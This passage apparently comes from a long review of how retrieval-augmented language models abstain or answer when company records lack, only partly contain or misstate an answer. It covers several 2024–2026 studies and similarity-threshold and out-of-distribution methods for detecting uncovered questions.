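Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, seem to contradict the main result of DeclineCraft. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and let the models decide when to search. Search raised accuracy from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent but lowered correct abstention from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. (The changes of 24.0 and 12.8 per cent that the study reports are relative to the starting values.)

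The difference probably lies in the questions. Xie and colleagues asked who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, and what the capital of Georgia is, without stating whether they meant the country or the American state. A model can detect the problem with these questions before it searches, and the search then returns passages that seem to answer them. The question about copper horse armour is sound, and a model can discover that the answer is missing only by checking the records. So a search is useful when the records lack the answer, but it can be harmful when the question is faulty or incomplete, as when the employee leaves out her start date. Incomplete questions had the lowest abstention rate of all, at 27.7 per cent without search and 22.0 per cent with it.

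The two studies agree on repeated search. Xie and colleagues allowed OpenAI's o4-mini up to 19 rounds of search. Its accuracy stopped improving after about seven rounds, while its abstention kept getting worse. GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones in the same conversation, which is a concern for any assistant that answers most of the questions it receives.

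The retrieved passages made the largest difference. Six models abstained in 89 to 99 per cent of cases when all the relevant passages indicated that the question had no answer, but in only 16 to 20 per cent when all of them seemed to support an answer. Passages indicating that a question had no answer made up just 13 to 22 per cent of what the search returned, since documents rarely state what nobody knows. A handbook has the same weakness if it sets out the German and British rules without stating that it has none for other countries.

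Writing such passages afterwards helped only a little. When the researchers added ten for every question, abstention rose from 50.2 to 53.8 per cent, perhaps because the search ranked the passages too low. Instructions worked better. Telling the model that it may abstain, showing it examples, or having it first judge whether the question has an answer raised abstention to between 60 and 63 per cent, and accuracy fell by less than two points. However, the DeclineCraft prompt already included an instruction to decline, and the models still failed on 44 per cent of the unanswerable questions after one search.

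### Limits of the experiment, and the strongest models of autumn 2026

DeclineCraft covers only Minecraft. An organisation's records may be messier than the Minecraft wiki, with more errors and no reliable dates. The prompt did not warn the models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge. A sentence giving the date of the records might prevent many premise denials, but Thakur and colleagues did not test this.

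Language models wrote the questions, checked them and scored the replies. The model that labelled the replies as abstentions, denials or attempts agreed with the majority of three student annotators on 96 per cent of a sample of 70. The replies that were hardest to label began with an abstention and then denied that the item existed. The results could be biased towards Gemma 4 31B, which struck the best balance between abstaining and answering, because it had checked the questions and a smaller Gemma model labelled the replies. However, two judges from other developers gave the same label as the smaller model in 93 and 87 per cent of about 1,000 cases, so any such bias is unlikely to explain Gemma 4 31B's lead.

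A more serious limit for anyone choosing an assistant today is the selection of models. To keep costs down, the researchers tested mostly open models and the cheaper versions of commercial ones, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They tested no Claude model and none of this autumn's flagship models. Stronger models may do much better, as GPT-5.4 did on the few near misses in the test on company documents.

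The available results for current flagship models come from other kinds of test. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and let them abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2 per cent of the questions and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0 per cent. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only about 5 percentage points on average. The rise was significant for two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). Astra's high rate therefore has little to do with detecting that the answer is missing. The model may tend to abstain whatever the question, or it may often lack the relevant knowledge. Results could also differ in a test that removes a passage from the records instead of an answer option.

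*AA-Omniscience* (2025) measures what models can recall, using 6,000 questions on economically important subjects. Scores range from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and abstentions leave it unchanged. The best model scored 4.8 in November 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the latest standings with 54, according to *All evaluations*, a page from Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test.

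That is a large improvement, but a model can raise its index by answering more questions correctly, without getting any better at declining the ones it can't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has an index of 46 and answers 68 per cent of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 22 per cent wrong and declines about 10 per cent. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer rather than declining about two times in three.

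## Questions the records answer only in part

Each question in DeclineCraft was about one fact, which the records either contained or lacked, but people who write to a support desk often ask several things at once. The employee in Kraków, for example, might ask how many weeks of parental leave she gets, whether she can take them in two blocks, and whether she keeps her company phone during her leave. If the handbook has general rules on blocks and phones but no number of weeks for Polish contracts, a good reply answers her questions about blocks and the phone and tells her that the assistant found nothing on the number of weeks.

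### Google's test for sufficient context

Later studies of incomplete evidence build on a definition from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google researchers. It calls the retrieved passages sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. The answer may be spread across the passages, as long as the model doesn't have to guess how the pieces connect. Passages that state only that Bob's mother was born in New York don't settle where Bob was born. They would be sufficient if they also stated that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

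Context can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false, because Joren and colleagues wanted a label that a program could assign while someone waits for a reply, when no correct answer is available for comparison. An outdated passage that wrongly grants sixteen weeks is therefore sufficient context for the colleague in Berlin.

To test whether a model could assign the labels, the researchers labelled 115 questions and their passages by hand. They made the set deliberately hard, and in many cases the passages named the right person or thing without containing the answer. They then told Gemini 1.5 Pro to break each question into smaller ones, answer those from the passages, and output 1 if the passages were sufficient or 0 if they were not. Its labels matched the human ones in 93 per cent of cases. Labels based on whether the known correct answer appeared in the passages matched in only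 81 per cent, and a working assistant could not use that method because it would not have the correct answer.

In the hand-labelled set, 52 questions came with passages that were insufficient to answer them. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers to 40 per cent of these questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 37 per cent and GPT-4o to 15 per cent. Each model declined to answer at least half. The models date from 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

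In a post for Google, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), go further and suggest that passages make a model more confident and so less willing to abstain. Their example is Gemma, which gave wrong answers to 10.2 per cent of questions without passages and to 66.1 per cent with insufficient ones. But the second figure appears to cover only the questions for which the passages fell short, and these may be harder. Joren and colleagues also report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84 per cent of questions without passages and on 52 per cent with them. That count includes questions whose passages contained the answer, where a model should stop abstaining. DeclineCraft is a better test because it gave models the same unanswerable questions with and without passages, and its results suggest the opposite effect.

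Passages that don't contain enough information to answer a question can still help a model answer it. On the larger public test sets, the leading models correctly answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions with insufficient passages. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the passages supplied one fact needed for the answer and the model supplied another from memory. An assistant that blocked every reply without sufficient context would lose all these correct answers.

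The label has only two values, so the employee's question gets a 0 even though the handbook covers two thirds of it, the same as a question the handbook doesn't cover at all. *SURE-RAG* (2026) still puts partial and irrelevant evidence under one label, "insufficient". *S2G-RAG* (2026) has a model give a verdict and list the missing facts, such as a nationality or a place of birth. A program can use that list to search again, and could also use it to tell the employee which part of her question is still unanswered.

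### Partial evidence can tempt a model to answer

Small models abstain less when the passages contain part of the answer. *CLADE* (2026) tested this with pages that gave only the answer's broader category, as if staff read in a handbook that they must submit "a leave form", but not which one. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8 per cent of questions when the page did not give the answer or its category, but on only 55.3 per cent when it gave the category. For two other models of similar size, the abstention rate fell by 27 and 32 percentage points. Many of the extra answers were wrong. When the page gave the answer itself, 84 to 95 per cent of the models' answers were correct, compared with 46 to 59 per cent when it gave only the category.

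In that test the models chose from answer options, which probably made guessing easier. When they had to write the answer themselves, none named the exact answer from a page that gave only the family. In 17.5 to 45 per cent of cases they replied with the family. Such a reply is true, but someone who needs to know which form to submit can't act on it.

*The RAT* (2026) found a similar pattern when it sorted questions by how many of the relevant documents the search had returned. Assistants abstained most often when the search returned none of them, less often when it returned some, and least often when it returned all. Part of that decline is appropriate, since some of the relevant documents may be enough for a correct answer.

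### A verdict for each part of the question

A single score for the whole reply can't show whether a model answered the parts of a question that the records cover and left the rest unanswered. Mohammadi (2026), an independent researcher working alone, therefore scored each part separately in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small pilot study.

Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions on British immigration, studying abroad and software. In one, an applicant asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the university wants, and whether an average of 70 per cent is enough. Each question had six versions of the reference material. Three covered one part, two covered two parts, and one covered all three. This made 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

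Mohammadi designed the partial versions to make an unsupported conclusion easy to draw. In one, the material states that the user must pay the health surcharge for visa holders, and that family members have the same right to NHS care as the main visa holder. It doesn't state what the payment buys, so a model that concludes healthcare is then free for the whole family is going beyond the material.

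Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times under each of two prompts. The plain prompt called the model an advisory assistant and gave it the material. The other prompt added an instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question that the material did not cover.

On a part the records did not cover, a model was marked correct if it said nothing, referred the user elsewhere or said it didn't know. Any claim about that part counted as an error, even if it was true or hedged, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on X". On covered parts, Mohammadi distinguished correct answers from those that came from the material but added something it didn't support. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all the replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, then judged them again.

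| Share of parts, in per cent | Uncovered: unsupported claim (Haiku as judge) | Uncovered: unsupported claim (Sonnet as judge) | Covered: unsupported addition (Haiku as judge) | Covered: unsupported addition (Sonnet as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, plain prompt | 71 | 85 | 25 | 56 |
| Llama, plain prompt | 90 | 93 | 26 | 41 |
| Haiku, with the instruction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Llama, with the instruction | 6 | 9 | 8 | 19 |

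The plain prompt didn't include an instruction to keep to the material, so its high rates of unsupported claims show what an organisation can expect if it gives a model documents without that instruction. They don't show that the models were unable to do so. With the instruction, unsupported claims on uncovered parts almost disappeared, whichever model judged the answers. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which left 7 per cent of the covered parts unanswered, while Haiku answered them all.

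The instruction worked far better here than the request to decline did in DeclineCraft, probably in part because it forbade the models to use their own knowledge. Mohammadi's material was also short and had none of the passages a search returns that are related to the question but don't answer it.

An organisation can also split the question into parts before passing it to the model. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) does this to study errors. For each part, one prompt tells the model to answer from the evidence alone, or to return a fixed code if the evidence doesn't clearly support an answer. A second prompt also allows general knowledge. If only the second prompt produces an answer, that answer probably came from the model's memory. The employee in Kraków could then see which parts of her reply come from the handbook.

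### Answers that are stronger than the records

Once the models had the instruction, they seldom added new facts. Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. In the software scenario, the material included "many job sites prohibit bots", and a model turned this into a flat "No". It also turned "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" into a need for explicit consent. One answer gave the required score as 6.5, where the material had "Most programmes require 6.5".

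An applicant with an English score of 6.0 might read that last answer and give up, although some programmes would accept her. She would have trouble noticing the error even if she opened the source, because the answer is about the right subject and gives the same number, 6.5, but leaves out the word "most". Rules in staff handbooks often include similar qualifiers, such as "usually" or "with a manager's approval", and a model that reduces a rule to yes or no is likely to drop them.

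### How the choice of judge changes the result

The two judges disagree most about these strengthened answers. With the instruction in place, the weaker judge found unsupported additions in 2 per cent of Haiku's covered parts, and the stronger judge found them in 17 per cent of the same replies. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but 2 per cent is probably too low.

Changing the judge also changed the comparison between the models. Under the plain prompt, the Haiku judge rated 54 per cent of Haiku's parts as correct and 44 per cent of Llama's, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The Sonnet judge rated 30 per cent of Haiku's parts as correct and 32 per cent of Llama's, so Haiku no longer had an advantage. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, since switching to the Sonnet judge increased the number of additions counted in Haiku's answers more than in Llama's. But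 the two models also write differently, and Mohammadi points out that the data can't separate the two explanations.

People also find these cases hard. They can easily tell whether a reply answers a question, but it is much harder to tell whether it claims slightly more than its source. In a first check by hand, before there was a separate verdict for additions, Mohammadi and the Haiku judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts. In the last check, which included that verdict, Mohammadi agreed with Haiku on 20 of 30 parts and with Sonnet on 22. Rereading showed that some of the errors were Mohammadi's own.

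RAGAS, a widely used program that measures how much of a reply its source supports, marked down all twenty replies that Mohammadi gave it, including five that he judged free of errors. One reason is that it treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A company that tuned its assistant to raise this score could unintentionally teach it not to say when information is missing.

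The pilot has considerable limits. One person wrote the cases and the marking rules and was the only human who checked the verdicts. One of the two models tested was also a judge, and both judges are Anthropic models. The 200 replies on uncovered parts in each run concern only 40 different gaps, so a score of zero doesn't mean that Haiku never fills a gap. The effect of the instruction is unlikely to be an accident of the marking, because it is very large and similar under both judges, but the figures for strengthened answers are much less reliable.

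### Singapore's method of removing one fact at a time

Mohammadi wrote every case by hand, which is impractical for an organisation with many assistants. In Singapore's public service, an extreme example, officers created 12,000 chatbots in 115 agencies between August 2024 and February 2025, according to the *AIBots* page of GovTech, the government's technology agency. Two GovTech staff worked with a researcher from the National University of Singapore on an automatic test.

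*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) builds its test questions from an organisation's documents. A language model breaks the text into single facts and writes one question and answer for each. A program then discards questions whose keywords or embeddings are too similar, so that each remaining answer should depend on one fact alone. To test a question, the program gives the model being tested every question-and-answer pair except the one for that question. The model should abstain, because the only source for the answer is gone.

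The researchers applied this to four sets of Singaporean policy documents, which gave 135 questions on immigration, 112 on pensions, 55 on traffic rules and 29 on health insurance. They tested only GPT-4o, using three prompts, and gave it either all the remaining pairs or the five most similar to the question.

| Abstention, in per cent | No documents | All remaining pairs | Five most similar pairs |
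|---|---|---|---|
| Cite a fact, or write "no citation" | 1.8 | 26.6 | 40.2 |
| Rely strictly on the context, or write "I don't know" | not tested | 49.2 | 60.7 |
| Report the context as someone's opinions | not tested | 32.0 | 38.4 |

The strict prompt worked best, but GPT-4o still answered almost four in ten questions whose answers the researchers had removed. Even with this prompt and the five most similar pairs, only a third of its answers were acceptable. About 26 per cent of these questions therefore got an unacceptable answer, which could mean a wrong figure or a missing deadline.

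Giving the model all the remaining pairs lowered abstention under each prompt, which agrees with the DeclineCraft finding that more text makes models abstain less. Abstention also varied by subject. Under the strict prompt with five pairs, GPT-4o abstained on 84 per cent of the traffic questions but only 51 per cent of the pension questions. Foo and colleagues relate such differences to how complex and how specialised each subject is, but this explanation is little more than a guess, because there were only four subjects and one of them had only 29 questions.

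GPT-4o's results look much worse than those in Mohammadi's pilot, and the model's age can't be the whole reason. Llama 3.1 8B is older and smaller, yet it made unsupported claims on fewer than one in ten uncovered parts. The difference may come from the material. A pension question in *Know Or Not* comes with five other pension rules that resemble the missing one, and the strict prompt lets the model combine related facts. Some answers may have been legitimate, because the filter removes questions with similar wording but the remaining rules could still imply the missing one.

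The researchers also tried to catch wrong answers afterwards by having a Gemini model check the answers with a web search. The model rated 59 per cent of the unacceptable answers as factual, so passing such a check is little evidence that an answer is acceptable. A warning from such a checker still deserves attention, because almost all the answers it flagged as false were unacceptable.

### How an organisation can test its own assistant

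A company can run the same test on its handbook, by hand or with the open-source program that Foo and colleagues published. It picks a rule, such as the twelve weeks for British contracts, and writes a question that the rule answers, preferably in the words of a real enquiry. It then deletes the rule from a copy of the records and asks the assistant the question, with the usual search and instructions. The German rule stays in, so the deletion creates a near miss. The company also knows the correct answer from the deleted rule.

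The company has to delete every copy of the rule, because an assistant that finds one in a slide deck, a list of common questions or an old email is right to answer. The company should also ask each question with the rule still in place, because otherwise an assistant that declined everything would get full marks.

Some of the test questions should combine a rule deleted from the records with one that remains, and staff should mark the answer to each part separately. They should look for answers that deny the question's premise or leave out words such as "most" or "usually", since an automatic judge may overlook these. If the judge is a second model, the company needs to check a sample of its marking by hand, and to do so again whenever it changes the judge or the marking rules.

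A small test gives only a rough estimate. If an assistant fails on five of 100 questions, its true failure rate could plausibly lie between 2 and 11 per cent. One run isn't enough either. In Mohammadi's early trials, even with the model's randomness set to zero, one case produced the same verdicts in nine of ten runs one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

Published scores for the underlying model cannot replace a test of the whole assistant. UNICC's *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026) describes an audit of an assistant that answers from World Bank documents. One of the audit's four tests checked whether the assistant refuses questions outside its scope. The audit treats the model, the search and the surrounding safeguards as one system, on the grounds that nobody can infer the safety of the whole from the model's documentation. Model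 comparisons can still help an organisation make a first choice of model, and GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark* now applies the *Know Or Not* method to several models, with questions on the same four policy areas.

### When the records contain a wrong answer

Deleting a rule shows what an assistant does when information is missing, but not what it does when the rule is there but wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested both situations with three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered 1,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, half from the Natural Questions dataset and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two articles.

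Each question came with five passages, in four versions. The last column of the table gives the average share of questions the models answered when prompted to abstain if the context lacked enough information.

| Condition | The five passages | Correct behaviour | Answered, in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All support the right answer | Answer | 79.3 |
| Degraded | Three support it, and two are similar passages without the answer | Answer | 79.0 |
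| Missing | Five similar passages without the answer | Abstain | 1 or less |
| Misleading | One altered passage that supports a wrong answer, and four without any answer | Abstain | 41.6 |

A program made each misleading passage by replacing the right answer with another of the same type. For instance, it changed the singer Tami Lynn's name to Anne Archer and the year of Mount Etna's last eruption from 2017 to 1997. The program could make a clean replacement for only 532 of the questions. Setiawan read 200 of the results and found 26 that made no sense, including one that replaced the Dutch Empire with a brewery. The models answered slightly more often when these 26 were left out.

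The instruction that had worked almost perfectly when evidence was missing often failed when the evidence was misleading. When the models answered, they repeated the planted error in 63 per cent of cases and gave the correct answer in 3 per cent. Telling them to reason about the context first reduced the share of questions they answered from misleading passages from 41.6 to 37.8 per cent, but it also made them decline more questions they could have answered correctly.

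The average combines very different results for the two sets of questions. By the figures for each model, the three answered about 63 per cent of the misleading Natural Questions but only 20 per cent of the HotpotQA ones. Setiawan suggests that a false name disrupts the chain of facts in a HotpotQA question, so the model detects an inconsistency. A simpler explanation may be that the models abstained because the evidence was incomplete, since the misleading version appears to include only one of the two articles that such a question needs. If so, the 63 per cent figure is the better guide to how often the models rely on a single false passage.

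This behaviour is understandable, because the prompt told the models to use only the context, and the altered passage counts as sufficient context under Google's definition, which does not require the answer to be true. The models also had little other knowledge to draw on, since they answered only 12 per cent of these questions correctly without any passages. Larger models remain untested in this design, but size alone may not prevent the problem, since GPT-4o also abandoned correct answers when it received wrong passages in the test described earlier.

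Setiawan tried two checks that compare the passages with the model's memory. In the first, the model answers once with the passages and once without, and abstains if the two answers differ and it is confident in the one from memory. This cut the share of questions answered from misleading passages to 13.3 per cent, but it also cut the share answered from supportive passages from 79.3 to 33.4 per cent and rejected half of the answers that had been correct. In the second, a separate program looks for contradictions between the passages and the model's answer from memory. It did about as well against misleading passages, at 14.0 per cent, and kept more of the good answers, but it failed when the model's memory contained the same error as the passage. Setiawan presents both checks as ways of studying the problem and does not recommend either for use.

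These checks would do almost nothing for a staff handbook. A model would not have learned how many weeks a particular company grants, and both checks accept the passages' answer when the model's own is missing or uncertain. Comparing several documents or running a second, independent search might work better, but Setiawan leaves both to future work. Neither would help if the outdated German passage is the only one on the subject, so the company has to replace that passage when it changes the rule.

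## Measuring how far a question lies from the records

A company can measure how often its assistant fails by deleting rules from a copy of its handbook and counting the mistakes, but to predict whether the assistant will fail on a question an employee has just typed, it needs a signal that is available before the reply is sent. The easiest one to obtain is the similarity score, because the search has already calculated it.

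### The usual rule and its threshold

The formula for the cosine, with q for the question's embedding and d for the passage's, is:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The program calculates the numerator by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the products. It calculates the denominator by multiplying the lengths of the embeddings, where the length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If q is (3, 4) and d is (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

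Many assistants then apply a fixed threshold. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) describes how this works in LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building such systems. The program gives the model only the passages that score above the threshold. If none do, the model receives no passages and the assistant can abstain. The designers of an assistant for midwives, among others, have tested such a threshold.

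The rule treats a high score as evidence that the records contain the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) relies on the same assumption when it uses the highest cosine among the retrieved documents to measure how readily the knowledge for a question is available. A company can't copy a threshold from another system, as the paper's scores show. They came from a small embedding model, and half of the 1,000 questions scored 0.275 or less, partly because the search failed for 320 of them and the researchers recorded those as 0. A threshold of 0.7 would have rejected most of the questions. Among company documents, which are unusually similar to one another, the same threshold might exclude very little.

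It is better to set the threshold from the company's own data. In *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this by scoring questions they knew the records could answer and setting the threshold so that 95 per cent of them passed. If a company has no such questions, a language model can write some from its passages. In tests with medical records, the method flagged more than 99 per cent of general-knowledge questions as lying outside the records, whether the threshold came from existing questions or generated ones.

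This procedure sets only one of the two error rates, the share of answerable questions that are refused, at about one in twenty. How many unanswerable questions get through depends on how much lower they score than answerable ones, and for a near miss the difference may be very small.

### Earlier work on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers were trying to detect unfamiliar inputs well before companies built assistants that search documents. A program trained to sort photographs into ten categories will put any photograph into one of the ten, even if it shows something that was not in the training data. Researchers call such a photograph "out-of-distribution" because it doesn't come from the same source as the training photographs.

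*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the probability that a model assigns to its own top answer. Taken alone, this probability can mislead badly. A network for recognising handwritten digits gave its top answer a probability of 91 per cent when the input was random noise. But unfamiliar inputs still tended to get lower probabilities than familiar ones, so the measure could rank inputs by familiarity. For a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, it separated photographs of those objects from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It worked less well for a program that labelled parts of speech and was trained on newspaper articles, with an AUROC of 0.80 for tweets and only 0.61 for blog posts, which are closer in style to a newspaper.

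Hendrycks and Gimpel also suggested a rough scale for these values, though they called it debatable. They rated values above 0.9 as excellent, above 0.8 as good, above 0.7 as fair, above 0.6 as poor, and anything lower as a failure.

Their signal comes from the model that gives the answer, but other researchers measured how far a new input lies from the examples the model has already seen. Philipsen and Moeslund (2020), in *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, wanted to automate work in slaughterhouses, where mistakes are expensive. They found that a network's error on a new three-dimensional scan grew with the distance to the nearest scan in its training data. They proposed that a site set its distance threshold by how serious an error it can accept or, while a system is new, by how much human help it has available. A personnel department could likewise set its threshold by how many questions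 a week its staff have time to answer.

The nearest known example may be an oddity, so Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measured the distance to the k-th nearest one:

rₖ = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z is the embedding of the new input and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest embedding among the known examples, both scaled to length 1. For a collection of 50,000 training images, k was 50. The threshold was set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. About 11 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed on average, but 39 per cent did when they came from a closely related collection.

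For embeddings of length 1, the square of this distance equals 2 − 2cos, so a similarity of 0.85 corresponds to a distance of 0.55. If k is 1, the method therefore ranks questions exactly as the top score does. A larger k reduces the effect of a single odd neighbour, but it also counts against a question that only one passage in the handbook answers.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the shape of the known data as a whole:

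D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

In this formula, μ is the average of the known embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how widely the embeddings spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. The formula measures distance in units of the usual spread. Suppose the known examples have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and the two vary independently. A new input 2 units from the average in the first direction is at a distance of 1, which is ordinary. An input 2 units away in the second direction is at a distance of 4 and is probably unfamiliar.

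In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied this distance to a model trained to summarise BBC news. They left out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking. The distance separated chat dialogues and informal internet stories from BBC news with AUROCs of 0.97 or more. For articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the AUROC was 0.65. Subtracting the distance to a broad collection of web pages raised this to 0.83, because the difference measures how much closer a text is to BBC news than to writing in general.

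In a second test, with a translation model, the subtraction made the result worse for one test set, legal text, which scored 0.51 with the plain distance, no better than guessing, and 0.39 with the adjusted distance. Ren and colleagues found that legal sentences shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be why the model's embeddings placed them so close to that data. This is a concern for organisations whose records consist of rules, because a question about a missing rule will also share most of its words with the existing rules.

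### Distant subjects are easy and near misses are hard

All of these methods detected distant inputs more easily than close ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the distances to document search. They used two sets of records, 18 medical textbooks and a large collection of abstracts of medical papers. For each set, they measured how well the top score distinguished between questions written from those records and questions taken elsewhere. The AUROC for general-knowledge questions was above 0.99 with both sets. For other medical questions, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 with the textbooks and from 0.66 to 0.83 with the abstracts.

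The lower figures may be too pessimistic because Li, Zhang and colleagues counted every question from another set as outside the records, and a collection of medical abstracts may well answer some of the medical questions. A high score for those questions would be correct, even though they were labelled as outside the records.

More elaborate distances did not help much. With the abstracts, the 32nd nearest passage was a worse guide than the nearest one for all three sets of medical questions. The Mahalanobis distance, tested with the textbooks, reached only 0.72 to 0.80 even for general-knowledge questions, which the top score had separated almost perfectly. The researchers attributed this to having too few examples for so many dimensions. For embeddings of 384 numbers, the size the small model above produces, the covariance matrix has nearly 74,000 separate entries, and a staff handbook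 has too few passages to estimate them.

An embedding model that works well for search may not provide a good threshold for detecting questions the records do not cover. Of six models, the one specialised in medicine led to the most accurate answers on a medical examination but was the worst at detecting such questions. A company that has chosen its embedding model because it finds the right documents therefore still has to check whether the model's scores show when a question falls outside the records.

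### Why the German passage scores so well

The passage on German contracts matches the question from Kraków in nearly everything except the country. Suppose it scores 0.85 (the scores here are invented). Suppose also that the company does have a Polish rule after all, in the annex on "family absence", and that this passage scores 0.70 because its wording is so different. A threshold of 0.80 admits the German passage and blocks the Polish one, which contains the answer. A threshold of 0.65 admits both, and one of 0.90 admits neither. No threshold can admit only the Polish passage, because it has the lower score.

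The score measures how similar two texts are in topic, so a passage can score highly without containing the missing number. Holdcroft and colleagues attribute this to how developers train embedding models. The training teaches the models to place related texts close together, but it does not require a passage to meet every condition in the question.

Two papers on image recognition describe a similar weakness. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance methods easily recognise images very different from the training data, but give unfamiliar images that resemble it scores like those of familiar images. It attributes this to extreme examples in the training data and proposes a way to deal with them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such repair can work,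 because being far from the training data is not the same as belonging to a new category.

In their simplest example, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known categories with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them. This part of the argument applies less to a staff assistant, because general embedding models have been trained on text about both Poland and Germany and can represent the difference.

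Another finding by Li, Lu and colleagues applies better to company records. Even when the embeddings contain the relevant difference, it occupies a small part of them, and a distance adds up the differences in every direction. They improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. But they had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best choice for one kind of image made the method worse on other kinds. The country of a contract is probably also a small part of an embedding, one detail among hundreds. A company that knows countries cause trouble can check whether any retrieved passage mentions Poland, but it can't write such a check for every detail an employee might ask about.

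### The gap between the best passage and the rest

Holdcroft and colleagues looked for a better signal in the other scores on the list. When a search finds the right document, they reasoned, that document often stands clear of the rest. A failed search tends to return many passages on the same subject with almost the same score. They tested six signals that need no further model and no extra computing time worth mentioning. Three are enough to follow the argument. For the k highest scores s₁ to sₖ, in descending order:

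top score = s₁

score gap = s₁ − sₖ

top score × standard deviation = s₁ × σ, where σ = √( Σ(sᵢ − μ)² / k ) and μ is the average of the k scores

Two invented questions with five scores each show the difference.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.85, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Top score | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Score gap | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.007 | 0.108 |
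| Top score × standard deviation | 0.006 | 0.091 |

A threshold on the top score gives the same result for both questions, but the gap is fifteen times as large for B, and the product is about fourteen times as large.

The distance to the k-th neighbour instead suggests that the records cover question A better, because the fifth passage is at a distance of 0.58 for A and 0.95 for B. When two questions have the same top score, a larger gap always means a more distant k-th neighbour. The two methods disagree because the distance measures whether the records contain much material near the question, while the gap measures whether the search singled out one passage. Neither measures whether that passage contains the answer.

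### Results for 11 search methods

The study covered 28 sets of questions. Four require ordinary matching by meaning, such as looking up a scientific claim. Twelve require logical reasoning, in fields such as mathematics, programming or economics, and another twelve involve conditions about time. The 11 search methods were one keyword search, seven embedding models and three models trained for questions that need reasoning. A search counted as successful if at least one relevant document was among the first 25, and the gap was the difference between the scores of the first and 25th documents.

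The table gives the average AUROC over the 11 methods, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Type of question | Top score | Score gap | Top score × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by meaning | 0.69 (0.583–0.754) | 0.75 (0.626–0.805) | 0.76 (0.650–0.810) |
| Conditions about time | 0.58 (0.472–0.649) | 0.66 (0.526–0.709) | 0.67 (0.510–0.720) |
| Logical reasoning | 0.55 (0.520–0.611) | 0.62 (0.605–0.653) | 0.62 (0.590–0.650) |

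On logical questions, the top score was close to guessing with every method. The two alternatives had AUROCs about 0.07 higher on average and barely differed from each other, so a company that changes its rule could use either. Both are still weak. An AUROC of 0.62 is poor on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale. It means that in more than a third of the pairs of one successful and one failed search, the failed search has the larger gap.

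The benefit also depends on the search method. With keyword search, the gap was slightly worse than the top score on ordinary matching (0.695 against 0.701) and only slightly better on logical questions. This is relevant to company documents because keyword search found more of the needed documents than embeddings did in the test on the fictional technology company.

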